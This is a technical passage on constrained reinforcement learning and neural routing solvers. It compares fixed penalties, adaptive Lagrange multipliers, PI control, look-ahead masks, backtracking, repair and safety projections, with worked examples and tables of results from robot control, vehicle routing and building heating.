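All four versions with fixed weights performed worse than the model they started from. The tuned weights put 80% of the total weight on staying in the drivable area, the original model's weakest point, but compliance with that rule still fell. Normalising first helped in every pairing, but no method reached 99% on both of the rules shown. In a second set of scenes, which tested recovery from unusual positions, PPO with Lagrange multipliers scored slightly higher than the new method (0.536 against 0.516).

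The order of operations also mattered for school mathematics problems, where the aim was to give short answers subject to constraints on correctness and format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, combining first produced answers of about 120 tokens, and 73.1% of the answers were correct. Normalising first produced answers of about 257 tokens, and 88.7% were correct.

### Adjusting the weight during training

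A Lagrange multiplier replaces the search over fixed weights with a rule that changes the weight as training goes on. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost C and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

where d is the limit and η is a step size. Between these updates, the learner trains on the penalised reward r − λc as usual.

The weight is a running sum of past violations, so it responds late. In a constructed example, the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the starting cost is 40. The right weight is 1, and after each update the policy's cost changes by 20 · (1 − λ) but never falls below zero. The middle columns show the results of the rule above.

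| Update | λ | Cost | λ with PI control | Cost with PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 70 | 1.24 | 42 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 29 | 1.16 | 29 |
| 9 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.03 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 3 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 32 | 1.00 | 25 |

The cost climbs to 70 before the weight is large enough to push it down. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above 25, so it reaches twice the right value just as the policy comes back within the limit. This makes the policy far too cautious, and its cost drops to zero. The weight then falls too far, and by update 15 the policy is violating the limit again.

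The last two columns use proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard engineering technique that keeps the running sum and adds a second term proportional to the current violation, here 0.03 · (C − d). This term raises the weight as soon as a violation occurs and removes the increase as the violation shrinks. In the example, the cost peaks at 48 instead of 70 and settles at the limit without a second violation of any size. Ramirez and colleagues used damping from a PI controller to solve the cosine problem, which no fixed weight could solve.

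PI control adds its own settings and does not always help. Belouadah and colleagues tested a version of PPO with PID control, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing. On a simulated half-cheetah with a cost limit of 25, its reward was about 2,800, compared with about 1,840 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. On the PointGoal navigation task, its reward was only 6.4, while the ordinary multiplier reached 21.8. Different controller settings might have improved the PointGoal result.

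### An early comparison with fixed weights

In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues compared fixed weights with reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which learns at three speeds. The value network learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest, so that the policy can respond to each weight before it changes much. The value network learns from the discounted penalised reward, but the multiplier responds to the designer's actual constraint, such as average torque over an episode. RCPO can therefore be used with constraints that a value network could not easily learn.

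The robots started with a multiplier of zero, and their final results were mixed:

| Robot | Torque (limit 25%) | Reward | Best fixed weight above zero that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 73 | 12 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 592 | 824 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,139 | 866 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606 | None |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | 0 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,032 | 1,012 |

The half-cheetah results support feedback most strongly, because the fixed weights either allowed too much torque or removed all the reward. But even with the multiplier, its final torque was above the limit, as were the walker's and the hopper's. The walker also performed far worse with the multiplier than without any penalty, when it met the constraint with 24.6% torque and earned 3,364. The comparison tried only three weights above zero, spaced far apart, so a careful search might have found better ones.

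Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. They illustrate this assumption with a robot that satisfies a torque limit by using no torque. The theorem therefore does not rule out convergence to a feasible policy that does nothing.

### Several constraints at once

If a constraint takes a long time to satisfy, its multiplier can grow so large that it ruins training. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by giving an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the value network's errors exploded, and the agent's performance collapsed.

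Their solution is to make all the weights add up to 1. Each constraint k has an adjustable number z_k, the main reward has a fixed number a₀, and the weights are

λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

with the remainder going to the main reward. This limits the size of the updates but still allows one constraint to dominate. With a single constraint, the ratio of the penalty weight to the reward weight is λ/(1 − λ), so the delivery robot's threshold of 4 corresponds to λ = 0.8. With normalised weights, the agent that had faced the impossible rule trained without the collapse.

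With many constraints, the main reward can now get too little weight. For example, if a₀ is 0 and five constraints each have z = 2, the main reward gets only 2.6% of the total. In the arena, the agent could handle each of five constraints separately, but with all five at once, it obeyed them and never learned to reach the goal.

Roy and colleagues therefore added success to the list of constraints, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. An agent that does nothing violates this constraint, so the constraint's weight rises. The agent rarely reaches the goal at first, so they also raise the weight on the ordinary reward, which includes credit for getting closer, to match the success constraint's weight whenever that is larger. In the example with five constraints, if the success constraint also reaches z = 2, the weight on the ordinary reward rises from 2.6% to about 16%.

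With this change, the agents learned to reach the goal while meeting all five behavioural limits on average, in runs of 10 million steps with five random seeds. The failed search over three weights took about 100 times as many steps as one of these runs. The same method also worked with four constraints in a much larger game world, though training took up to 50 million steps.

The success constraint encourages the agent to pass through infeasible policies on the way to a better feasible one. This is acceptable in a video game, but it means more violations during training. The designer also has to know that a 99% success rate is achievable. If it isn't, the weight on success will keep rising and the other constraints will count for less.

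### Acting before the limit

An ordinary multiplier rises only after the average cost exceeds the limit. Two recent methods act earlier by using a fixed penalty whose slope depends on how close the policy is to the limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call their method IP3O. Let x be the estimated cost minus the limit. Above the limit, the penalty is ηx, where η is now a fixed penalty factor. Below the limit, it becomes a small bonus:

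η · α · (1 − e^(x/α))

The bonus grows as the policy moves further below the limit, but it soon levels off, so the agent gains little from becoming extremely cautious. With α = 0.5, the bonus grows 37% as fast half a unit below the limit as it does at the limit, and 2% as fast two units below.

The paper states that the method solves the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. This seems to conflict with the example of the lorry that earns 1 per tonne and has a capacity of 10 tonnes. There the multiplier is 1, but with η = 2 and α = 0.5, the best load is about 9.65 tonnes. The bonus makes the lorry leave a margin, which can be useful when estimates are noisy but reduces the reward.

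Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a limit of 25 on three collections of simulated robot tasks. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two collections and slightly more than the best method on the third. They set α by hand for each collection, at 0.5, 0.1 and 1. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two running robots, rewards rose but violations became frequent, so the method still needs tuning, though the problem is smaller than the one it replaces.

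*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, a penalty that gets steeper as the policy approaches the limit. At a distance g below the limit, its slope is 1/(τg), where τ is a constant. With τ = 2, the slope is 0.05 at ten units below the limit and 0.5 at one unit below. Within 1/τ² of the limit, or beyond it, the slope stays at τ so that it doesn't become infinite. An extra reward, given only near the limit, encourages the agent to explore actions that strongly affect the cost.

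With this barrier, the lorry's optimal load is 9.5 tonnes when τ = 2 and 9.9 tonnes when τ = 10. The loss of reward is 1/τ in both cases. This matches the paper's general bound of m/τ for m constraints, ignoring a further term for the extra exploration reward.

The method, PCPO, had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on average in all four of the running tasks that Yang and colleagues report in their main table. On the half-cheetah, it earned 3,747 at a cost of 432, with a limit of 450. A standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier earned 3,303 at a cost of 515, and its results varied much more between runs. These limits permit hundreds of units of cost per episode, so the experiments show how well the method uses a budget rather than whether it can eliminate violations. (An unrelated projection method from 2020 is also called PCPO.)

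Belouadah and colleagues keep the multiplier but speed up its response to violations. In their method, CSPO, the effective weight is

λ + αw · max(0, C − d)

where α is between 0 and 1, and w is roughly one divided by the square of the constraint's gradient. The gradient measures how much the cost changes when the policy's parameters change. If the cost is 10 above the limit, α is 0.3 and the gradient has a length of 2, the correction adds 0.75 to the weight. If the gradient has a length of 0.5, the correction adds 12, because the policy has to change much more to bring the cost down by the same amount. α is roughly the fraction of the violation that each correction aims to remove.

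The measurements include how often the average cost exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training, how many rounds of training it takes to recover, and how much reward the agent keeps while recovering. These show problems that a final average would not. On a simulated humanoid, recovery took an average of 2.3 rounds where the gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large, with almost no loss of reward in either case. The slower recovery is partly deliberate, since a large correction could overshoot where the gradient is large.

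CSPO had the best return among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal, its return was 23.8, compared with 21.8 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. But on the half-cheetah, its return was about 2,010, compared with about 2,800 for the PID-controlled method and about 2,870 for FOCOPS, which both met the limit. CSPO used an α of 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. Belouadah and colleagues propose setting α automatically instead, in proportion to the violation divided by the limit.

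### When the limit is zero

All of these experiments allowed some violations. With a limit of zero, the update for the multiplier becomes

λ ← λ + ηC

and since costs are never negative, λ can only rise or stay the same. It rises as long as violations continue and stops when they stop.

This works well for a fully skilled delivery robot. With a step size of 0.1, the robot cuts through the forbidden zone in every episode until λ passes 4, which takes about 40 updates. It then switches to the permitted route, and λ stays just above the threshold. Training reaches a sufficient weight in a single run, and the designer doesn't need to know how much the robot gains from a violation.

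A robot that completes only half of the permitted routes it starts may get stuck. Suppose it first takes the forbidden shortcut every time, so λ passes 10 after about 100 updates. At that weight, the shortcut has a negative net reward and an attempt at the permitted route loses 2 on average, so the robot waits. λ then stays constant because the robot no longer violates the rule, and the robot does not improve because it no longer practises. If the limit on violations were positive, λ would fall while the robot waited, and the robot would eventually start moving again.

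If some violations are unavoidable, for instance because people bump into the robot, λ never stops growing, just as it did with the impossible rule in the arena. A designer can cap λ or normalise the weights, but then the final weight depends partly on the cap or on when training stops.

When the cost limit is zero, the methods that act before the limit is reached can no longer do so, because no policy can have a cost below zero. IP3O becomes an ordinary linear penalty with a fixed weight of η, and the barrier in PCPO becomes one with a fixed weight of τ. CSPO still adds its correction during violations, but its derivation assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible at zero. Its automatic setting for α also jumps to its maximum at almost any violation.

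A designer could instead estimate the threshold by using feedback with a small positive limit. With a budget of 0.1 for the delivery robot, the multiplier stays near 4, which is the minimum for an exact penalty. The designer could then fix the weight somewhat above 4 and continue training with no budget. In general, the multiplier at a positive limit gives only a lower bound on the threshold, because an agent usually gives up its least profitable violations first.

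Feedback has two further weaknesses, whatever the limit. It controls only an average, so it does not rule out the rare episodes with severe violations that Tetteh and Fleming measured. The multiplier also usually starts at or near zero, so early in training the agent faces little or no penalty for breaking the rule.

### Choosing limits and step sizes

Feedback removes the need to choose a weight, but the designer still has to choose a limit. Roy and colleagues make this easier by using costs of 0 or 1 per step, so that the limit is the share of time that the agent may spend breaking a rule. With other costs, the designer may first have to find out which limits are realistic. Yang and colleagues, for example, set each limit at half the cost that an agent incurred after 10 million steps of training without constraints. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit for a hard constraint, because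 it is zero.

The step size is harder to choose. Like a fixed weight, it depends on the units of measurement, because it converts a cost into a change in the weight. The values in use vary enormously. Tessler and colleagues used 0.0000005 for their robots, while Belouadah and colleagues used 0.035. Roy and colleagues used 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 in the larger game world. These numbers are not directly comparable, since the methods measure costs differently and update the multiplier at different intervals, but they show that a step size from one project may be useless in another.

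Ramirez and colleagues argue that a poor step size is less harmful than a poor weight, because the step size affects how well the learner solves the problem, while the weight changes which problem it solves. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Every fixed weight they tried either violated the requirement or exceeded it and lost accuracy. With a multiplier, the average came out at 70% for step sizes that differed by several orders of magnitude.

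That was a small classification problem, where the learner could measure the constraint precisely at every update. In reinforcement learning, the learner estimates the cost from a limited number of episodes, so chance also affects the multiplier. Roy and colleagues found that updating the multiplier very often, with data mostly from older versions of the policy, made it overshoot and kept it from settling. In the arena, they updated the policy every 200 steps but the multiplier only every 2,000, and they based each multiplier update on only the latest 2,000 steps.

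## Reward alone compared with masks, projections and repair

A penalty, whatever its weight, affects only what the agent learns, so the trained policy can still break the constraint. Other methods enforce constraints outside the reward. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent makes each choice, and projection replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Repair changes a finished solution that breaks a constraint, for example by moving a parcel from an overloaded lorry to one with room.

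Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, discussed when to use a mask and when to use a penalty. A mask is simple if the program can easily tell which partial solutions cannot be extended to feasible ones. The program can't easily do this for the travelling salesman problem with time windows, for example. They suggested a penalty for such problems but left the experiment to future work. Researchers have since tried it, and time windows have become a standard test of how well a penalty works.

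### A choice that looks permitted

The usual mask for time windows removes stops that the driver has already visited or would reach too late. In *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) give a small problem in which this mask fails. The depot is open from time 0 to 7, and stops 1, 2 and 3 have the windows [1, 4], [2, 4] and [2, 6]. A driver who arrives early has to wait.

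Suppose that the drive takes 1 hour from the depot to stop 1, 1 hour from stop 1 to stop 2, and 2 hours between stop 3 and anywhere else. The driver reaches stop 1 at time 1 and has two choices:

| Next stop | Arrival | Last stop | Arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 2 | 2 | Stop 3 | 4 | On time everywhere, back at the depot at 6 |
| Stop 3 | 3 | Stop 2 | 5 | Stop 2 closed at 4 |

The mask allows both choices because the driver would reach either stop before it closes. But after going to stop 3, the driver can no longer reach stop 2 in time, so no later choice can make the tour feasible.

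A look-ahead mask would catch this mistake. For each candidate stop, it checks whether a driver who went there next could still reach each of the other remaining stops in time by driving directly from there. If any stop would be unreachable, the mask removes the candidate. With 50 stops left, this takes about 2,450 checks.

The look-ahead mask can still miss a trap further ahead. Suppose two stops would remain after the candidate, each 2 hours away and closing in exactly 2 hours. The candidate passes the check because the driver could reach either stop in time, but the driver could not reach both.

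An exact mask would permit a stop only if at least one order of the remaining stops met every window. Twenty stops have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. A clever program can skip most of them, but no known method is fast on all large problems. A driver with an exact mask could find a feasible tour by taking any permitted stop at each step, so computing the mask must be about as hard as finding a feasible tour, which is NP-hard.

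The difficulty is smaller with several lorries, because another lorry can leave the depot at time 0 and serve the stop the first one missed.

### Penalties with and without a look-ahead mask

Bi and colleagues compared using a penalty alone with using a penalty plus a look-ahead mask, a combination they call proactive infeasibility prevention (PIP). They used POMO, a network that builds a tour one stop at a time. The reward was the negative of the sum of the tour length, λ times the total lateness, and the number of late stops. They call λ a Lagrange multiplier but kept it at 1.

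In a variant called PIP-D, an extra part of the network learns to predict the mask, so the program doesn't have to compute it throughout training. This made training 5.8 times faster with 100 stops.

They tested each method on 10,000 problems of each kind, generating eight tours per problem. Each table cell gives the share of tours that were infeasible, then the share of problems for which all eight tours were infeasible.

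| Time windows | Stops | Penalty only | PIP | PIP-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 1.75%, 0% | 0.32%, 0% | 0.28%, 0% |
| Easy | 100 | 2.11%, 0% | 0.15%, 0% | 0.06%, 0% |
| Medium | 50 | 14.92%, 3.77% | 4.53%, 0.90% | 3.83%, 0.65% |
| Medium | 100 | 18.77%, 0.12% | 3.88%, 0.19% | 3.34%, 0.03% |
| Hard | 50 | 39.26%, 35.25% | 5.54%, 2.67% | 6.76%, 3.07% |
| Hard | 100 | 100%, 100% | 31.49%, 16.27% | 13.18%, 6.48% |

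On the easy problems, the penalty accounts for most of the feasibility. A network rewarded only for short tours produced no feasible ones, but adding the penalty made about 98% of tours feasible, and at least one of the eight attempts at each problem succeeded. Even on the medium problems with 100 stops, the penalty-only network left 0.12% unsolved, slightly fewer than PIP.

On the hard problems with 100 stops, the penalty alone produced no feasible tours, even with ten times as many attempts. Very few orders of the stops are feasible in these problems, because the windows are on average half as wide as the map, while the tour is about 51 times as long as the map is wide.

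The same pattern appeared in a shipping problem where a freighter must not be loaded too heavily for the depth of each port. With 100 ports and strict limits, the penalty-only network failed on 99.85% of problems and PIP-D on 7.91%.

These results are for one moderate penalty weight, so some of the failures may come from too small a weight rather than from the difficulty of the search. The penalty for a single late stop is 1, the width of the map, plus an amount for the lateness, so a late tour can get a higher reward than an on-time one if it saves enough driving. Bi and colleagues found that a larger λ reduced the number of infeasible tours but made tours longer, and they chose 1 as a compromise.

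On the hardest problems, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced PIP-D's failures from 6.48% to 5.63% of problems but increased the run time from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

A designer may also not need the mask throughout training. On the medium problems with 50 stops, PIP took 120 hours to train. Training with the penalty alone, then adding the mask for a final 1% of extra training, took 61 hours and gave about the same share of infeasible tours, 4.45%. However, the tours were longer, exceeding those of the conventional solver LKH-3 by 4.56% on average, compared with 2.91% for full PIP.

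### Going back a step

Unlike PIP, *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) can undo its choices. It starts with a look-ahead mask and builds a tour as usual. If the mask forbids every remaining stop, it goes back one step, forbids the choice it just undid and picks another.

With unlimited steps back, the method always produces a feasible tour if one exists, and it can produce any feasible tour. But the search could take extremely long, so in practice the number of steps back is limited. When the program reaches the limit, it permits all unvisited stops and finishes the tour, even if it is late. The limit is low during training, so the reward still includes a penalty for lateness.

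On hard problems with 100 stops, all of LMask's tours were feasible. They were on average 0.21% longer than those of PyVRP, a conventional solver. LMask took 18 seconds on the whole test set, while PyVRP took 4.3 hours. PIP-D took 31 seconds and failed on 6.60% of the problems.

This success depends on the trained network as well as on backtracking. Li and colleagues also tested two simple rules that could backtrack but had no trained network, and both failed on every hard problem with 100 stops. The network has to make choices good enough that a limited number of corrections will suffice, and it learns to do this from a penalised reward.

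### Repairing a finished tour

In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a network to repair its own tours. In their method, Construct-and-Refine, one part of the network builds several tours, and another part improves them in up to 20 steps. Each step removes a few legs of a tour and reconnects the pieces. Both parts learn from a reward with a penalty for violations. When a repair improves a tour, the result also serves as a training example for the first part.

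The table compares the methods on hard problems with 50 stops. The gap is how much longer the feasible tours are than a conventional solver's.

| Method | Problems without a feasible tour | Gap | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 37.27% | 1.635% | 4 seconds |
| PIP | 2.67% | 0.177% | 7 seconds |
| LMask | 0.00% | 0.10% | 6 seconds |
| Construct-and-Refine without look-ahead mask | 0.01% | 0.014% | 51 seconds |
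| Construct-and-Refine with PIP | 0.00% | 0.005% | 52 seconds |
| LKH-3 | 0.12% | reference | 7 hours |

The LMask figures come from a separate test with a different reference solver and different hardware, so small differences mean little. (All the gaps are small because so few tours are feasible that most of them are close to the best one.)

The fourth row is the most informative about rewards because that version has no mask for time windows. The network receives the windows as inputs, and its repair part also receives the current tour's arrival time and lateness at each stop. But late stops are still allowed, so the network learns to avoid them only from penalties and its own repaired tours. With the repair part, failures fell from 37% to 0.01%.

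The two parts have to learn together. When Bi and colleagues trained the repair part separately on tours from an already trained PIP network, the combination still failed on 2.59% of problems, hardly better than PIP alone. The short repair never succeeded when it started from random tours. Variety among the first tours also matters. Without a bonus for it, the version in the fourth row failed on 0.58% of problems.

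With 100 stops, the 2026 study used windows twice as wide as in the earlier tests, so its "hard" problems are easier. The penalty-only network failed on 38% of them, compared with all of them in the earlier tests. PIP failed on about 7%, and Construct-and-Refine with PIP on 0.02%. On the original, tighter windows, Construct-and-Refine failed on 3.52% of problems. LMask solved all of its own problems with the tighter windows, but the comparison is unfair because Construct-and-Refine had trained only on the wider ones.

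A conventional solver can also do the repairs. In 2024, Bi and colleagues gave LKH-3 about five seconds for each of the hard problems with 100 stops. It failed on 53% of them from its usual starting point and on 0.21% when it started from PIP-D's tours.

### What masks cost

A mask that is easy to compute can still make learning worse. Bi and colleagues studied a delivery problem in which lorries have limited capacity, some customers send goods back, and there are limits on route length and delivery times. A program can easily check whether a stop fits into the current route, and another lorry can serve the stops that don't. But the strict mask removed more than 60% of the stops from the network's choices.

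With the mask, the network's solutions to problems with 50 customers were 9.17% longer than those of the conventional solver OR-Tools. With a penalty instead of the mask, they were 2.31% longer. With 100 customers, the masked network's solutions were 7.00% longer than those of OR-Tools, while those of the network with the penalty were 1.65% shorter. The masked network stopped improving early in training, while the network with the penalty learned more slowly but reached better solutions.

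Without the mask, about 2.6% of the solutions were infeasible. Construct-and-Refine repaired some of these, and a final step rebuilt the rest with the mask. This removed all violations and still left the gap at 0.46% with 50 customers. The mask was therefore useful as a last resort, even though it was harmful during training.

It is unclear why the mask did so much harm. The mask should not remove the best solution, since that solution is feasible. Bi and colleagues point to earlier findings that removing too many actions makes policies overly cautious. The difference in rewards may also have contributed, since only the unmasked network received a penalty.

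In a simpler problem where capacity is the only constraint, the mask helped slightly. Removing it raised the gap from 0.86% to 0.92%, and the network still found a feasible solution to every test problem. Reward was almost sufficient here, although a mask always prevents even the "unmasked" networks from visiting the same customer twice.

Another drawback is that a network trained with a mask may come to depend on it, because the mask prevents mistakes the network could have learned from. On the medium problems with 50 stops, 4.5% of PIP's tours were infeasible. When Bi and colleagues ran it without the look-ahead mask, this rose to 77%, compared with 15% for the network trained with only a penalty.

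### Penalties and projection in heating control

Routing programs can plan a whole tour before anyone drives it, but a heating system has to act continuously, so it cannot go back and repair a decision that has left a room too cold. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026) compares penalties with hard constraints for this task. A controller adjusts a simulated building's heating and ventilation every five minutes. Its score gives discomfort a weight of 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. The controller is required to keep every zone of the building within its comfortable temperature range.

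The first comparison used a planner that predicts the temperatures after each possible action and picks the best one. One version could not choose actions predicted to break the comfort requirement, and the other was penalised for doing so. With a penalty weight of 100,000, the two got the same score. At 3,000, the penalised planner let rooms become uncomfortable to save energy, and its score was 7.5% worse. At 1,000, it did almost nothing to keep rooms comfortable.

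The theory of exact penalties predicts this for an optimiser that solves its problem exactly. But the necessary weight varied between buildings. A weight of 10,000 was slightly better than the hard constraint on the original buildings but 3.9% worse on 48 new ones. In Phoenix, it was 11.6% worse. The hard constraint needed no weight, so it avoided this problem.

They then trained three policies with PPO, one with a fixed penalty, one with a Lagrange multiplier and one with a projection. For the projection, a model of each zone gives the set of airflow and heating levels that should keep the temperature in range, and the system replaces the policy's choice with the nearest point in that set. All three policies received the model's predictions as inputs. Each cell gives the loss from discomfort, then the total loss, both in thousandths per step.

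| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9, 92.3 | 21.3, 93.2 | 0.14, 61.4 |
| 150,000 | 11.3, 68.8 | 8.7, 67.1 | 0.12, 54.0 |
| 400,000 | 5.7, 49.9 | 2.2, 46.6 | 0.10, 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1, 48.7 | 0.6, 37.8 | 0.12, 40.0 |
| 3 million | 21.2, 47.1 | 1.6, 28.0 | 0.13, 57.2 |

The projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, so its policy could learn to save energy while the others were still learning to keep rooms comfortable. With a fixed penalty, the policy never learned to meet the comfort requirement. Its penalty weight of 0.6 was high enough in theory, since the planner's results imply that any weight above about 0.15 makes comfort worthwhile. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diffuse, because all zones shared one reward and a single cold room changed it only slightly. The multiplier rose from 1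 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps, which made violations easier to detect from the reward.

With longer training, the Lagrangian policy reached the lowest total loss, though discomfort was still about ten times as high as with the projection. The projected policy got worse after about 1.3 million steps, entirely because energy use and emissions rose. The cause is unknown, but one possibility is that PPO credits the action the policy proposed, while the building responds to the projected one.

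Only two runs of each method went beyond 400,000 steps, so the later rows are less reliable than the early ones. The projection did not eliminate discomfort, because its model is approximate and sometimes no available action can keep a room in range. In that case, the system uses the policy's action unchanged.

A designer whose model is good enough for projection may not need to train a policy. The planner with the hard constraint had a loss of 0.012 on the competition's hidden test buildings, while the trained policies had losses of 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with the projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty.

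### Penalties beside a provably safe method

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties on two tasks in which following the target path exactly would break the rule. In the first, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) follows a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross.

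Their own method, published in June, uses a backup policy that can steer the system into a small region where a simple controller is certain to keep it safe. At each step, the main policy proposes an action, and a projection replaces it with the nearest action after which the backup could still reach that region without breaking a rule. The main policy trains with this projection in place, and the learning signal accounts for it, which avoids the mismatch that may have harmed the projected heating policy.

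Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the typical distance from the intended path. The first three methods used soft actor-critic.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8%, 0.53 m | 47.3%, 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100%, 1.11 m | 99.9%, 1.14 m |
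| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0%, 0.52 m | 58.6%, 1.94 m |
| Provably safe, hand-designed backup | 100%, 0.97 m | 100%, 1.34 m |
| Provably safe, learned backup | 100%, 0.53 m | 100%, 0.59 m |

The high penalty came close to satisfying the hard constraint. The vehicle never left its lane in 10,000 episodes, and the quadrotor's worst violation was 4 millimetres. But both were about twice as far from the intended path as they were with the best provably safe version. The multiplier was much less safe than the high penalty.

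Provably safe methods do not always perform better. With a hand-designed backup, the quadrotor followed the path less closely than with the high penalty. CBF-RL, which uses a safety filter, also had no violations, but its errors were 1.75 metres for the vehicle and 3.71 metres for the quadrotor. A weak backup or a crude filter rules out many safe actions, and the policy cannot compensate for this.

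As with PIP, the policy relied on an external safeguard to satisfy the constraint. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection from the trained quadrotor policy, it violated the constraint in every episode. When they added the projection only after training, the quadrotor was always safe but followed the path 41–45% less accurately than when it was trained with the projection.

### What each method requires

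Each outside method requires knowledge or abilities that a penalty doesn't:

| Method | What the designer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A way to recognise violations afterwards | The policy may violate the constraint at any time |
| Look-ahead mask | A quick check of what each choice makes impossible | The check misses traps further ahead |
| Backtracking | The ability to undo choices | The budget runs out before the search finds a feasible solution |
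| Repair | A complete solution that the system can change before anyone uses it | The repair fails, or makes the solution worse |
| Projection | A model that predicts the result of each action, and a set of permitted actions that is simple enough to search | The model is wrong, or no permitted action exists |
| Provably safe projection | Known dynamics, a small region proved safe, and a start from which the backup can reach it | The real system differs from the model |

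The provably safe method also takes more computation. For the quadrotor, the backup took about 40 minutes to train and the main policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of permitted actions. Chen and colleagues point out that projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when the requirement concerns long-term or random outcomes, and that a penalty is the only option when no model connects the action to the requirement. For example, a robot handling an unfamiliar material might learn that it pressed too hard only when the material breaks.

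Even without a model, a designer can avoid relying on reward alone if the output is a plan that a program can check. Bello and colleagues noted that the system can discard infeasible solutions and sample again. Resampling is enough for problems like the easy time windows, where about 98% of the tours were feasible, but useless for the hardest ones, where none were. Reward is the only protection when the agent cannot predict a violation, undo it or test its actions before they take effect.

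Masks, projections and repair also rarely replace the penalty. PIP, LMask and Construct-and-Refine all train with one, because their masks and repairs are imperfect and work better when the network already tends to produce feasible tours. Bello and colleagues had suggested in 2016 masking the choices that are easy to recognise as infeasible and penalising the violations that remain.
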